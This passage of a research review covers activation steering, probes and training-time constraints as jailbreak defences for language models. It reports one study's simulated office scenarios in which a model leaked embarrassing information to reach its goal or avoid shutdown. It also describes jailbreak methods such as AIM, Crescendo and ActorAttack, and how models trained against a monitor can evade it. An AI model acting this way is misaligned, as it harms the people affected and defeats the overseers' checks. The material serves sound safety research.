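KL-then-steer improved the tradeoff between safety and response quality only slightly. To combine it with DPO, the researchers added both sets of weight changes to the model without further training. Jailbreaks succeeded 16.2% of the time on the merged model, compared with 14.3% on the model with DPO alone. Steering the merged model lowered the rate to 13.5%. With steering, it stopped a few more attacks of both types than the DPO model did, but scored 0.13 lower on MT-Bench.

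In the paper's results table, combining KL-then-steer, DPO and steering reduces jailbreak success from 20.3% to 13.5%, a 33% reduction. The abstract reports that the best method, which the conclusion identifies as this combination, prevents 44% of jailbreaks. No row in the paper's tables gives 44%, so 33% is the safer figure to cite.

### Did the vector and the training learn the same thing?

Stickland and colleagues found that steering strengths beyond −0.125 didn't make the DPO models any safer. They suggest this may be because the vector and the DPO training used similar data. The harmful half of the DPO examples came from the same dataset as the vector. Adila and colleagues' joint training of a LoRA and an activation adapter had the same kind of redundancy.

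Another result in the same paper fits this explanation less well. The researchers repeated the DPO training with a rank-1 LoRA, which can change each matrix's output along only one direction. The data were the same, so the overlap with the vector should have been about as large. But steering at −0.125 lowered this model's jailbreak success from 12.9% to 7.7%. Simple addition would give 12.1%, even using the effect of the stronger vector. With KL-then-steer added, steering lowered the rate from 13.8% to 10.6%.

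In these two cases, combining training and steering did much better than adding their separate effects would predict. The paper doesn't explain why. Besides having a lower rank, the rank-1 LoRA changed every weight matrix in a layer, while the standard one changed only two types. It may have left more unsafe behavior for the vector to correct, or made the model more responsive to the vector. The steered model's gain in safety came with an MT-Bench score of 6.01, the lowest of any DPO model in the study.

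These results make it hard to predict how steering will combine with training, even for one model, one vector and one dataset. The researchers conclude that steering vectors are useful in addition to fine-tuning but not as a replacement for it. They also warn against relying on their methods where failures would be very harmful, because a substantial share of attacks succeed even against the best combinations.

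### Steering only the suspicious prompts

Conditional steering could limit the damage to ordinary answers. Stickland and colleagues tried it with a probe at layer 20 that checks each prompt, and with Llama Guard 2, a separate language model that classifies prompts. Llama Guard 2 made fewer mistakes than the probe but roughly doubled the memory needed.

The probe wrongly marked 20% of MT-Bench questions as unsafe, while Llama Guard marked none. On the jailbreak test, the probe flagged 67% of prompts and Llama Guard flagged 70%. Some unflagged prompts were not clearly harmful, such as requests for fiction about a crime, but others were attacks that the classifiers missed.

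Both classifiers restored most of the lost helpfulness. On the KL-then-steer model at a strength of −0.5, the MT-Bench score rose from 6.43 to 6.59 with the probe and to 6.63 with Llama Guard, which matches the score without steering. But most of the safety gain disappeared. Steering every prompt had lowered jailbreak success by 2.7 points, compared with 0.8 points with the probe and 1.2 with Llama Guard.

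The classifiers flagged about two-thirds of the prompts but preserved less than half of the benefit. Unless this is noise, steering helped most on prompts the classifiers didn't flag. A second safeguard may matter most for those prompts, because a model's own training could easily fail on them too.

### Does it work better on other behaviours?

Steering had a much larger effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Stickland and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, in which the user suggested an answer at random. The model chose the suggested answer 71% of the time. Steering with a vector against sycophancy at a strength of −1 lowered this to 41% and raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 37%, with little change in the model's MT-Bench score.

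The KL-then-steer model did even better. Steering lowered its sycophancy from 68% to 35% and raised its accuracy from 28% to 41%, although its training had not been designed around this vector. Llama-2-7b-chat had far more room to improve on sycophancy than on jailbreaks, where most attacks already failed. Steering was also easier on this task because the vector could help the model choose a better answer without making it refuse anything.

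In an earlier experiment, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took all four measurements for each of seven behaviours. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* describes the experiment, which also used Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions to show more or less of each behaviour, then steered the fine-tuned models in both directions. GPT-4 rated how strongly the behaviour appeared in answers to 50 open-ended prompts, on a scale up to 10. The table gives the scores when both methods push in the safer direction.

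| Behaviour | Safer score | Neither | Steering only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | Higher | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Refusal | Higher | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |
| Hallucination | Lower | 3.28 | 2.60 | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Survival instinct | Lower | 4.75 | 4.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | Lower | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | Lower | 1.65 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
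| Coordinating with other AIs | Lower | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Panickssery and colleagues emphasise that for three of the seven behaviours, steering moved the fine-tuned models further in both directions. For safety, it is more useful to compare the combination of fine-tuning and steering with the better of the two alone. The combination did better only for corrigibility, where the gain was still smaller than the sum of the separate gains. For refusal, steering a model that had been fine-tuned to refuse lowered its score from 5.34 to 4.42, below the score of the model with neither fine-tuning nor steering.

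The researchers call such interactions counter-intuitive and don't explain them. Several scores were also too close to zero to fall much further. The fine-tuning was crude, and training on multiple-choice questions to reduce hallucination made it slightly worse in open-ended answers. Panickssery and colleagues note that better-tuned training would probably leave less for steering to add.

### When there is plenty of room to improve

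A lack of room for improvement can't explain every weak result. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) gave DPO and three steering methods the same number of examples from the same dataset. They applied each method separately to three instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The table shows averages over the three models for two jailbreaks: AIM, which assigns the model an unscrupulous character, and refusal suppression, which forbids common refusal phrases.

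| Method added | AIM success | Refusal-suppression success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| Fixed steering vector | 40.7% | 29.1% | 21.7% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% | 28.9% | 20.3% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 19.8% | 28.1% |

DPO stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that had worked. The fixed vector and the probe-based method stopped almost none, even though the models had plenty of room to improve. Over-refusal hardly changed either, so these interventions may have been too weak to have much effect. In the AlphaSteer experiments, a fixed refusal vector stopped nearly all attacks but ruined many answers to harmless requests. Weakening a vector to avoid this may also remove its benefit.

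Flow-based steering, which applies a learned transformation to the activations instead of adding one fixed vector, stopped about a quarter to a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It raised over-refusal about as much as DPO did and lowered general-knowledge scores from 65.9% to 61.6%.

On the smallest model, DPO improved steadily with more examples, while the fixed vector and the probe-based method hardly improved. Flow-based steering sometimes matched or beat DPO when both had only a small, carefully filtered set of examples. Steering may therefore be most useful soon after someone discovers a new kind of attack, when there are few examples to train on.

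Guan and colleagues didn't steer the DPO-trained models. They added a probe that could block harmful answers, but only to restore safety lost in later fine-tuning. Their main comparison therefore ranks the methods as alternatives and doesn't measure how much steering would add to a model that already resists more than 97% of these attacks.

### Training can change how a model responds to steering

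Models differ in how much safety they have left to gain, and they can also differ in how they respond to steering. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on only some tokens while a model writes, and reports gains for both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, with larger relative gains for the pretrained ones. With 20–40% of tokens steered, the pretrained Qwen3 models matched their instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks.

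The smaller gain after training is consistent with steering and training producing some of the same behaviour. The overlap was incomplete, since the steered Llama-3 pretrained models matched the instruction-tuned versions on safety but scored lower on helpfulness and honesty, partly because they wrote less fluently.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) describes a more detailed test, using a method that steers models towards honesty. The test was run on OLMo-3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. In the branch trained for chat, which includes explicit safety data, the steering score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end of training. In the branch trained to reason, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4.

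The proposed explanation is that safety training adds filters near the model's output that block attempts to change its character, while reasoning training preserves more of the internal structure that steering uses. The drop after DPO in both branches fits a simpler explanation, that DPO itself makes models harder to steer. Either way, a vector that works on an early checkpoint may have little effect on the finished model, and more alignment training may weaken its effect further.

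Training can change the effect of steering as well as weaken it. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones. An overall bias score can hide this difference, so a developer might think a vector still works when its effect has changed.

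The training method also matters. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared three ways of training the pretrained versions of three models: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, which, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On Gemma-2-9B, jailbreaks succeeded 59.1% of the time before this training, 44.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 38.6% after fine-tuning with reasoning, and 3.4% after ORPO.

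Before any constraint is added, these three versions of Gemma differ greatly in how many attacks succeed and how many harmless prompts they refuse. The version trained with ORPO left few successful attacks for a constraint to stop, but it refused 31.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Training with reasoning left many more successful attacks, but that version refused only 0.8% of the same prompts, so some added refusals from a constraint would be acceptable.

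The researchers also steered the trained models towards and away from refusal, and found that how reliably this worked depended on the model's architecture. No training method achieved all three of their goals: refusal spread over many components, safety without a loss of ability, and safety behaviour that small, targeted edits could correct. Improving one consistently made another worse.

### Steering with values instead of refusals

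If a vector adds little because it repeats what safety training taught, a vector learned from different material might add more. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, left harmful requests and jailbreaks out of their training data. They had first tried learning from such examples, but the results worked poorly on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Instead, Lowet and Kurzeja used the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a long document about the values and conduct it wants from them. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI follows these principles. It wrote a similar number about everyday subjects, such as gardening and home repair, based on a handbook about careful work that contains no ethics. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a small add-on for the model on each set, then subtracted the second add-on from the first. This is meant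 to remove the effects of the style and format that the two sets share, leaving the effects of the values.

They made two versions. One is a LoRA, which changes the weights. The other, which they call a ReLU steer, changes the activation at every layer:

h ← h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v.

The direction v, the weights w and the number b are learned, and α sets the strength of the steering. Steering changes the activation h only when w · h + b is positive. With w = (1, 0), b = −1, v = (0, 1) and α = 1, an activation at (0.5, 0) doesn't move, while one at (3, 0) moves to (3, 2).

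This makes the method similar to a constraint. Activation capping is the special case in which w is −v, b is the floor and α is 1. But capping acts only below its floor, whereas training penalizes a ReLU steer that stays inactive throughout a document, so the steer also changes activations when the model handles harmless text.

Lowet and Kurzeja trained both versions on pretrained models and applied them, without further training, to the instruction-tuned versions of those models. The table shows the results on Qwen3.5-4B. The refusal vector is an ordinary steering vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts. The other two rows show the subtracted versions, averaged over three training runs. All changes are in percentage points.

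| Test | No defence | Refusal vector | ReLU steer (activations) | LoRA (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed jailbreaks, average success | 34.9% | −24.0 | −23.4 | −30.9 |
| Crescendo, success | 99.2% | −8.3 | −15.3 | −23.9 |
| ActorAttack, success | 95.0% | −6.9 | −44.0 | −36.2 |
| Leaking information as an agent | 39.3% | −31.3 | −36.8 | −36.5 |
| Refusals on XSTest | 5.0% | +10.1 | +20.8 | +19.3 |
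| Coding, tasks solved | 45.8% | −1.9 | −7.7 | −20.8 |
| Tool use, accuracy | 78.3% | −0.9 | −13.1 | −14.3 |

Crescendo and ActorAttack are multi-turn attacks, in which another model gradually leads the conversation towards a harmful goal. They almost always succeeded against the undefended model, so its own training offered very little protection. Both versions lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points on average across the two attacks before the subtraction, and by about 30 after it. That is a large gain by the standards of this field, but about two-thirds of the attacks still worked.

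The comparison with the refusal vector somewhat supports the idea that steering complements safety training better when it draws on different material. The refusal vector did as well as the ReLU steer on fixed jailbreaks but much worse on multi-turn attacks. The directions in the ReLU steer were also almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it wasn't just a stronger push toward refusal. This evidence is indirect, because the methods also differ in how many layers they change and how many parameters they learn.

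Both versions also reduced misbehaviour that no user had asked for. In simulated office scenarios, the model had access to email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. It did so in 39.3% of runs without a defence and about 3% of runs with either version. A safety instruction in the system prompt had no clear effect.

System prompts also became less effective when more text followed them. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted passages from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and an attack. As the passages grew longer, the system prompt protected the model less, and eventually the model did worse than with no system prompt. The add-ons and the refusal vector, which act at every token, continued to protect the model.

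### The price of the extra protection

These gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja report that the refusal vector and the two subtracted add-ons raised refusal rates by 10 to 18 percentage points across two tests of over-refusal. On XSTest, the undefended model refused 5% of prompts, and the add-ons raised that to about 25%. Part of the protection probably comes from the model refusing more often in general.

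The version that changes activations lowered coding scores by 7.7 points, compared with 20.8 for the LoRA, which changes weights. Both versions harmed tool use about equally and had much smaller effects on general knowledge and school mathematics. The LoRA protected better against the fixed jailbreaks, so neither version was better overall.

An operator can change the strength α for each conversation, raising it when a user keeps trying to jailbreak the model and lowering it for everyone else. In tests at several strengths, the LoRA balanced stopping multi-turn attacks with answering harmless requests better than the refusal vector did. The ReLU steer had to be at its normal strength or above to stop more of these attacks than the refusal vector, and over-refusal was also higher at those strengths.

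The results varied widely between training runs. The three ReLU steers differed only in their random seeds, but they lowered Crescendo's success by 3.5, 14.3 and 28.2 points. The run with the largest reduction also refused harmless prompts most often. In the three other model families, the effects were generally smaller and less consistent. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test attacks optimised against the add-ons, the type of attack that defeated SaP.

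Each add-on was trained on a pretrained model and still worked after the developer had trained that model to follow instructions. LoRAs trained directly on the instruction-tuned versions were not consistently better, although they stopped more multi-turn attacks, especially on Qwen. A developer could therefore make an add-on before alignment training and keep using it afterward, though it may protect less well against multi-turn attacks.

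But the experiment didn't vary the amount of safety training. Lowet and Kurzeja attacked the instruction-tuned models with and without the add-ons, but did not report the same attacks on the pretrained models. They also didn't compare the add-ons with training the whole model on the same documents, or combine the two. They expect the add-ons to contribute less as developers put more of this constitutional material into ordinary training.

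## What happens if the steering or constraint is applied during training?

Developers can also use directions in a model's activations during training. The weights then store the benefit, so developers can deploy the model without any correction. One method adds a steering vector during fine-tuning, and others limit how training may change the weights or activations. But a direction used in training is a less independent test of whether the model is safe.

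### Adding the trait you don't want

Some training data teaches a model unwanted character traits, such as sycophancy, along with the intended task. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors, tries to prevent fine-tuning from changing the weights to produce those traits. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. The developer adds it to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

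Adding the unwanted trait with a vector during fine-tuning leaves the weights less to learn. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the gap between the model's predictions and the data, and the gap is smaller if the vector already makes the model as sycophantic as the data. Suppose the data fit best when an activation's position along the trait direction is 3, and the activation starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning moves it to 3. With a vector that adds 2, the activation is already at 3, so moving it would not improve the fit. It returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector.

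Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared this with subtracting the vector from a finished model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, which also made it hallucinate more. They suggest that the model can't easily tell a new true fact from an invented one, so training on new facts may teach it to state things it is unsure of.

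Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Both kinds of steering could return the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100. Subtracting the vector after training, at the strength needed to do this, reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%, and this method substantially lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, kept accuracy at 79% and hardly affected MMLU. One likely reason is that the weights can adapt to a vector that is present during training, but not to one subtracted later.

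Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical data without deliberate errors. It lowered sycophancy and hallucination to about zero, again with almost no effect on MMLU scores. Judging by these measurements, a developer who isn't sure whether a dataset is clean could use the method as a precaution.

### Less to learn, or a push the other way?

The weights having less to learn is only part of the explanation. In the example above, a vector that adds 4 would put the activation at 5, which is too high. Training would then lower it by 2, and when the developer removed the vector, it would drop to −1, below where it started.

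*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this kind of overshoot. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers while adding an "evil" persona vector. A model trained without the vector scored about 92 out of 100 for evil. Training with the vector reduced the score to 63 at a steering strength of 1, 33 at a strength of 2 and 3 at a strength of 9. But the vector improved the model's predictions of the training data only up to a strength of about 1. At a strength of 2, the predictions were worse than with no vector, although the protection was much better.

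The researchers also measured which way training pushed the activations. If L is the loss, v the vector and ε its strength, then

dL/dε = Σ ⟨∇L, v⟩,

where the sum runs over all steered tokens and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation. In the toy example, with a loss of (position − 3)², this derivative is 2(ε − 2). It is negative below a strength of 2, where training pushes towards the trait, and positive above it, where training pushes away. In the experiment, the cosine between the training push and the evil direction was 0.012 without the vector and −0.021 with it. After training, the steered model's activations lay less far along the evil direction than the original model's.

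This reversal helps explain why preventative steering can remove a trait a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made evil and trained it further on the same data. Its score ended 61 points lower with the vector than without it. If the vector had only prevented new learning, the old trait should have remained.

Grant and colleagues also changed the push without adding a vector. When they forced it to point away from the evil direction, the score after one pass through the data was 0.5, rather than the usual 90.0. But removing the push along that direction made almost no difference, and removing it during preventative steering weakened the protection without eliminating it. The reversal is therefore one part of how the method works.

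Steering during training also blocked some harmless learning. When the malicious answers in the training data were all in capital letters, the rate of capitalisation after training was 99.4% without the vector and 50.8% with it at a strength of 2. At strengths of 3 or more, steering blocked nearly all of both the evil trait and the capitalisation. A developer who uses steering while teaching a model a new style from imperfect data may lose part of that style.

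### Stopping bad behaviour from spreading

Preventative steering is a natural defence against emergent misalignment, because it aims to stop narrow training from changing a model's wider behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers. They asked it general questions and questions from the field it had trained on. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training without the evil vector and with it.

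| Training data | General questions | Questions in the same field |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

Averaged over the four datasets, the vector reduced misalignment on general questions by 96.6% and made incoherent answers less common. Kaczér and colleagues consider the drops in the last column a drawback, because they wanted a method that stops bad behaviour from spreading but still lets the model learn from the training data. A model that gives bad legal advice isn't useful, but the vector might block a customer's legitimate task in the same way.

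Changing the training data worked about as well as the vector. The researchers mixed in 5% ordinary questions and answers, chosen because misaligned models were much worse at predicting them than the aligned model was. This reduced general misalignment by 94.3% and left behaviour in the trained field almost unchanged, but it produced more incoherent answers than the vector did. The results for each dataset come from single runs, so the 2.3-point gap between the two methods is little evidence that one works better.

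Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3B model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%, but accuracy stayed at 66.0% when training added the evil vector at a strength of 1 and fell to 38.3% at a strength of 5. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses answers that the model writes itself, and a strong vector may spoil those answers before the model can learn from them. Inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt tells the model to be evil during training, caused no such loss.

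This is a serious limitation, because developers use reinforcement learning for much of their alignment training. Other ways of using vectors in reinforcement learning may work better. *VSPO* (2026) describes a method that uses steering to vary a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, so that training can make the desired behaviour permanent.

### Side effects on refusal

The tests so far measured traits, task performance and general misalignment, but not whether the model still refused harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) checked this for two traits on three models. They fine-tuned each model on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows HarmBench attack success at strengths 0 and 3, and how much of the trait remained at strength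 3. Without steering, trait scores ranged from 89% to 100%.

| Model | Attack success, hallucination | Hallucination left | Attack success, sycophancy | Sycophancy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector lowered attack success by 39 to 85 points but left most of the hallucination in place. Grant and colleagues also found that it protected only weakly against hallucination, lowering the score on Qwen2.5-7B from 99.3 to 86.0. In the audit, most of the safety gain came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% on every model, so a developer who looked only at the hallucination score would have concluded that the vector had almost no effect.

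The gain from steering may come mostly from preventing damage that the fine-tuning data would have caused. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data and 8% of the time after training on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data itself seems to have weakened Llama's refusals. Tang and colleagues did not report attack success for the original models, so their results don't show whether steering made any model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

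The sycophancy vector gave mixed results across safety benchmarks, so any one of them alone would have been misleading. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench did not change, the score on another jailbreak benchmark, StrongREJECT, improved from 67% to 61% (lower is better), and compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU hardly changed throughout, so a stable MMLU score is no evidence that refusal is stable.

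Each result comes from a single run, without confidence intervals, so small changes such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could be noise. The audit also doesn't show whether preventative steering is better than subtracting the vector later, because Tang and colleagues applied subtraction to the original models, whose trait scores were only 4% to 34%, and did not run the safety benchmarks with subtraction applied.

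### Keeping safety training away from other abilities

A developer can also use activations to decide which weight changes to allow. AlphaSteer, described earlier, keeps its correction out of the directions that harmless activations use. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to safety training. The "alignment tax" is the loss of general ability that safety training often causes.

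Their method, NSPO, first runs the original model on 1,000 ordinary prompts about common sense, mathematics and code. For each weight matrix W, it collects the inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If safety training changes W by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same. To achieve this, NSPO finds the directions that K barely uses, places them in the columns of a matrix U, and multiplies every safety gradient by UUᵀ.

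Suppose all the ordinary inputs lie on the x-axis. Projection then changes a gradient row of (3, 2) to (0, 2). Multiplying this row by an ordinary input of (5, 0) gives 0, so that input's output doesn't change. A harmful input of (1, 2) gives 4, so its output can still change. If the step is small enough, the projected update also never worsens the safety objective, because the inner product of a gradient with its projection equals the squared length of the projection, which here is 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4.

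The guarantee covers only the directions in the sample. Niu and colleagues treat a direction as unused if the ordinary inputs extend along it by less than a small threshold. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 prompts protected general ability better but left fewer directions for safety training to use, and safety got worse.

They trained two instruction-tuned models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. A safety classifier supplied the reward. SORRY-Bench, in the table, is a set of requests that a model should refuse.

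| Test | Llama3-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench, attack success | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

An ablation supports the claim that the projection lets NSPO improve safety while preserving most of the models' general abilities. GRPO without any restriction made the models safe but damaged those abilities. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the original model protected the abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO kept most of both. It also beat Safe RLHF and seven other training methods on most of the safety tests, though weaker tuning of the other methods may explain part of the gap.

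None of the study's 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal. A model can earn a safety reward by refusing, and mathematics or coding problems rarely look dangerous enough to trigger an unnecessary refusal. The projection matrix is built from ordinary prompts, so it may not protect harmless requests that sound harmful, whose activations could lie partly outside the sampled directions.

### Penalising movement along a safety direction

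NSPO protects a model's abilities during safety training, whereas the Safety-Direction Penalty protects its safety while it learns something else. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed the penalty in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* after finding that fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples could weaken refusal. On 300 harmful prompts, this training raised the share of harmful answers from 10.0% to 20.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% on Qwen2.5-7B.

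At each layer, they computed a safety direction s from 520 harmful requests, by subtracting the original model's mean activation on a compliant answer from its mean activation on a refusal. During fine-tuning, they measured how far each activation had moved along that direction, d = (h − h_original) · s, and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + γ × (average of d² over the chosen layers).

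If s is (0, 1) and an activation moves from (2, 1) to (5, −1), then d is −2 and its square is 4. The movement of 3 along the x-axis adds no penalty, so the model can still use other directions to learn. The penalty works like a soft constraint that applies only during training.

On the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough to reduce harmful answers to 11.3%. On the 3B model, Zhu and colleagues first penalised layers 20 to 26. Movement in those layers dropped to nearly zero, but the model did not become safe again, because its activations still moved along the safety direction in later layers. When they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, harmful answers fell back to 10.0%.

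The penalty had some drawbacks. After training, accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was 3.8 points below the original 3B model's and 2.0 points below the original 7B model's. On the 7B model, the penalty also restored safety partly by making long written reasoning less common, even though the fine-tuning data demonstrated such reasoning.

These two models were the only ones in the study where harmless reasoning data weakened safety while leaving reasoning intact, so Zhu and colleagues did not test the penalty on Gemma, Ministral or the 14B version of Qwen. They also chose the layers using the same 300 harmful prompts they used to measure success, and they did not compare the penalty with other defences.

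### When a safety check becomes a training signal

The first attempt on the 3B model shows the risk of using the same measurement both to train a model and to check its safety. Training left almost no movement along the safety direction in layers 20 to 26 but did not fix the behaviour, so an engineer who checked for that movement might have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

Preventative steering could mislead a monitor too. At a steering strength of 2, Grant and colleagues' trained model still scored 33 for evil, but its activations were lower along the evil direction than the original, harmless model's. They did not test a monitor on the trained model, but a monitor that measured only that direction might rate it as less evil than the original.

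A model trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while continuing the behaviour the monitor should detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in a passage quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Some researchers call training against a monitor "the most forbidden technique".

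Putting the constraint into training may produce a better model, but applying the same constraint again to the finished model then adds less protection than a developer who wants two safeguards might expect. A LoRA and an adapter trained on the same errors overlap in a similar way. Keeping the constraint out of training avoids this problem. KL-then-steer also largely avoids it, because it trains the model to tolerate steering on harmless prompts rather than to pass a safety check.

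### The case for using internal signals

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) argues that the worry doesn't justify a ban on research. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and developers already accept this for a model's visible answers. Some goals may also be much easier to specify with internal signals. For example, an answer alone may not show whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it recognised a test.

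Nanda also expects the risk to depend on what else the model could learn, because training tends to find the easiest solution. The internal signal has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to score well, but a weaker signal may be enough to tip training towards an honest solution that is nearly as easy. On this view, preventing emergent misalignment is one of the more promising uses, because a model can learn the narrow task without becoming bad in general.

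Commenters on Nanda's post mainly object that safety researchers need internal checks as a final test that has never been used in training. If bad behaviour seems to vanish after training on internal signals, the signals may just have stopped showing it. One commenter expects AI companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone first proves that it damages monitoring, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that internal checks are not yet reliable enough for that final test, and that losing one probe would not necessarily ruin every other method.

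The few experiments on this question are more encouraging than the warnings. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B with DPO to write fewer toxic replies, using either a text classifier or a probe to choose the better and worse replies. They then fitted new probes to the trained models. The score below is the chance that a new probe ranks a toxic reply above a non-toxic one; random guessing would score 0.5.

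| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | Score of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The original model's rate was 23%. Training with probes reduced toxicity slightly less than training with the classifier, but it left toxicity easier to detect inside the model. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training with probes favored keeping the features that separated good replies from bad ones. They used one small model and one random seed. Toxicity is also easy to see in text, so the results may differ for deception, where internal signals would be most useful.

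Reinforcement learning against probes has also worked in at least one case. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes probes that detect invented claims and grade the model's attempts to correct or withdraw them. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when it ran together with the probes. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processed the trained model's text. Changes in the trained model's own activations therefore couldn't directly raise its reward, and the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. The review notes that honesty was easy to learn here, since the model could state what it knew and admit ignorance otherwise.

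According to the review, training on internal signals is acceptable if developers keep other checks out of training and those checks don't tend to fail together with the training signal. A second probe trained on the same labelled answers as the one used in training could miss the same kinds of harm, so a constraint kept out of training needs different examples and preferably a different way of measuring harm.

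## What happens to the constraint when the model is fine-tuned again?

A constraint can often still detect harm after further fine-tuning, but there is much less evidence that its corrections still work. Companies routinely fine-tune released models for work such as coding or medicine, and even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on ordinary datasets of questions, mathematics and instructions. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions gave them to 19% to 31%, averaged over 12 datasets, depending on the model and benchmark.

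Fine-tuning the model again therefore creates two separate risks. The constraint may stop working, and the model itself may lose safety that then has to be restored by other means.

### An old probe on a new model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe to detect harmful requests on each of four pretrained models and applied it, unchanged, to two later versions of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek's larger model, R1.

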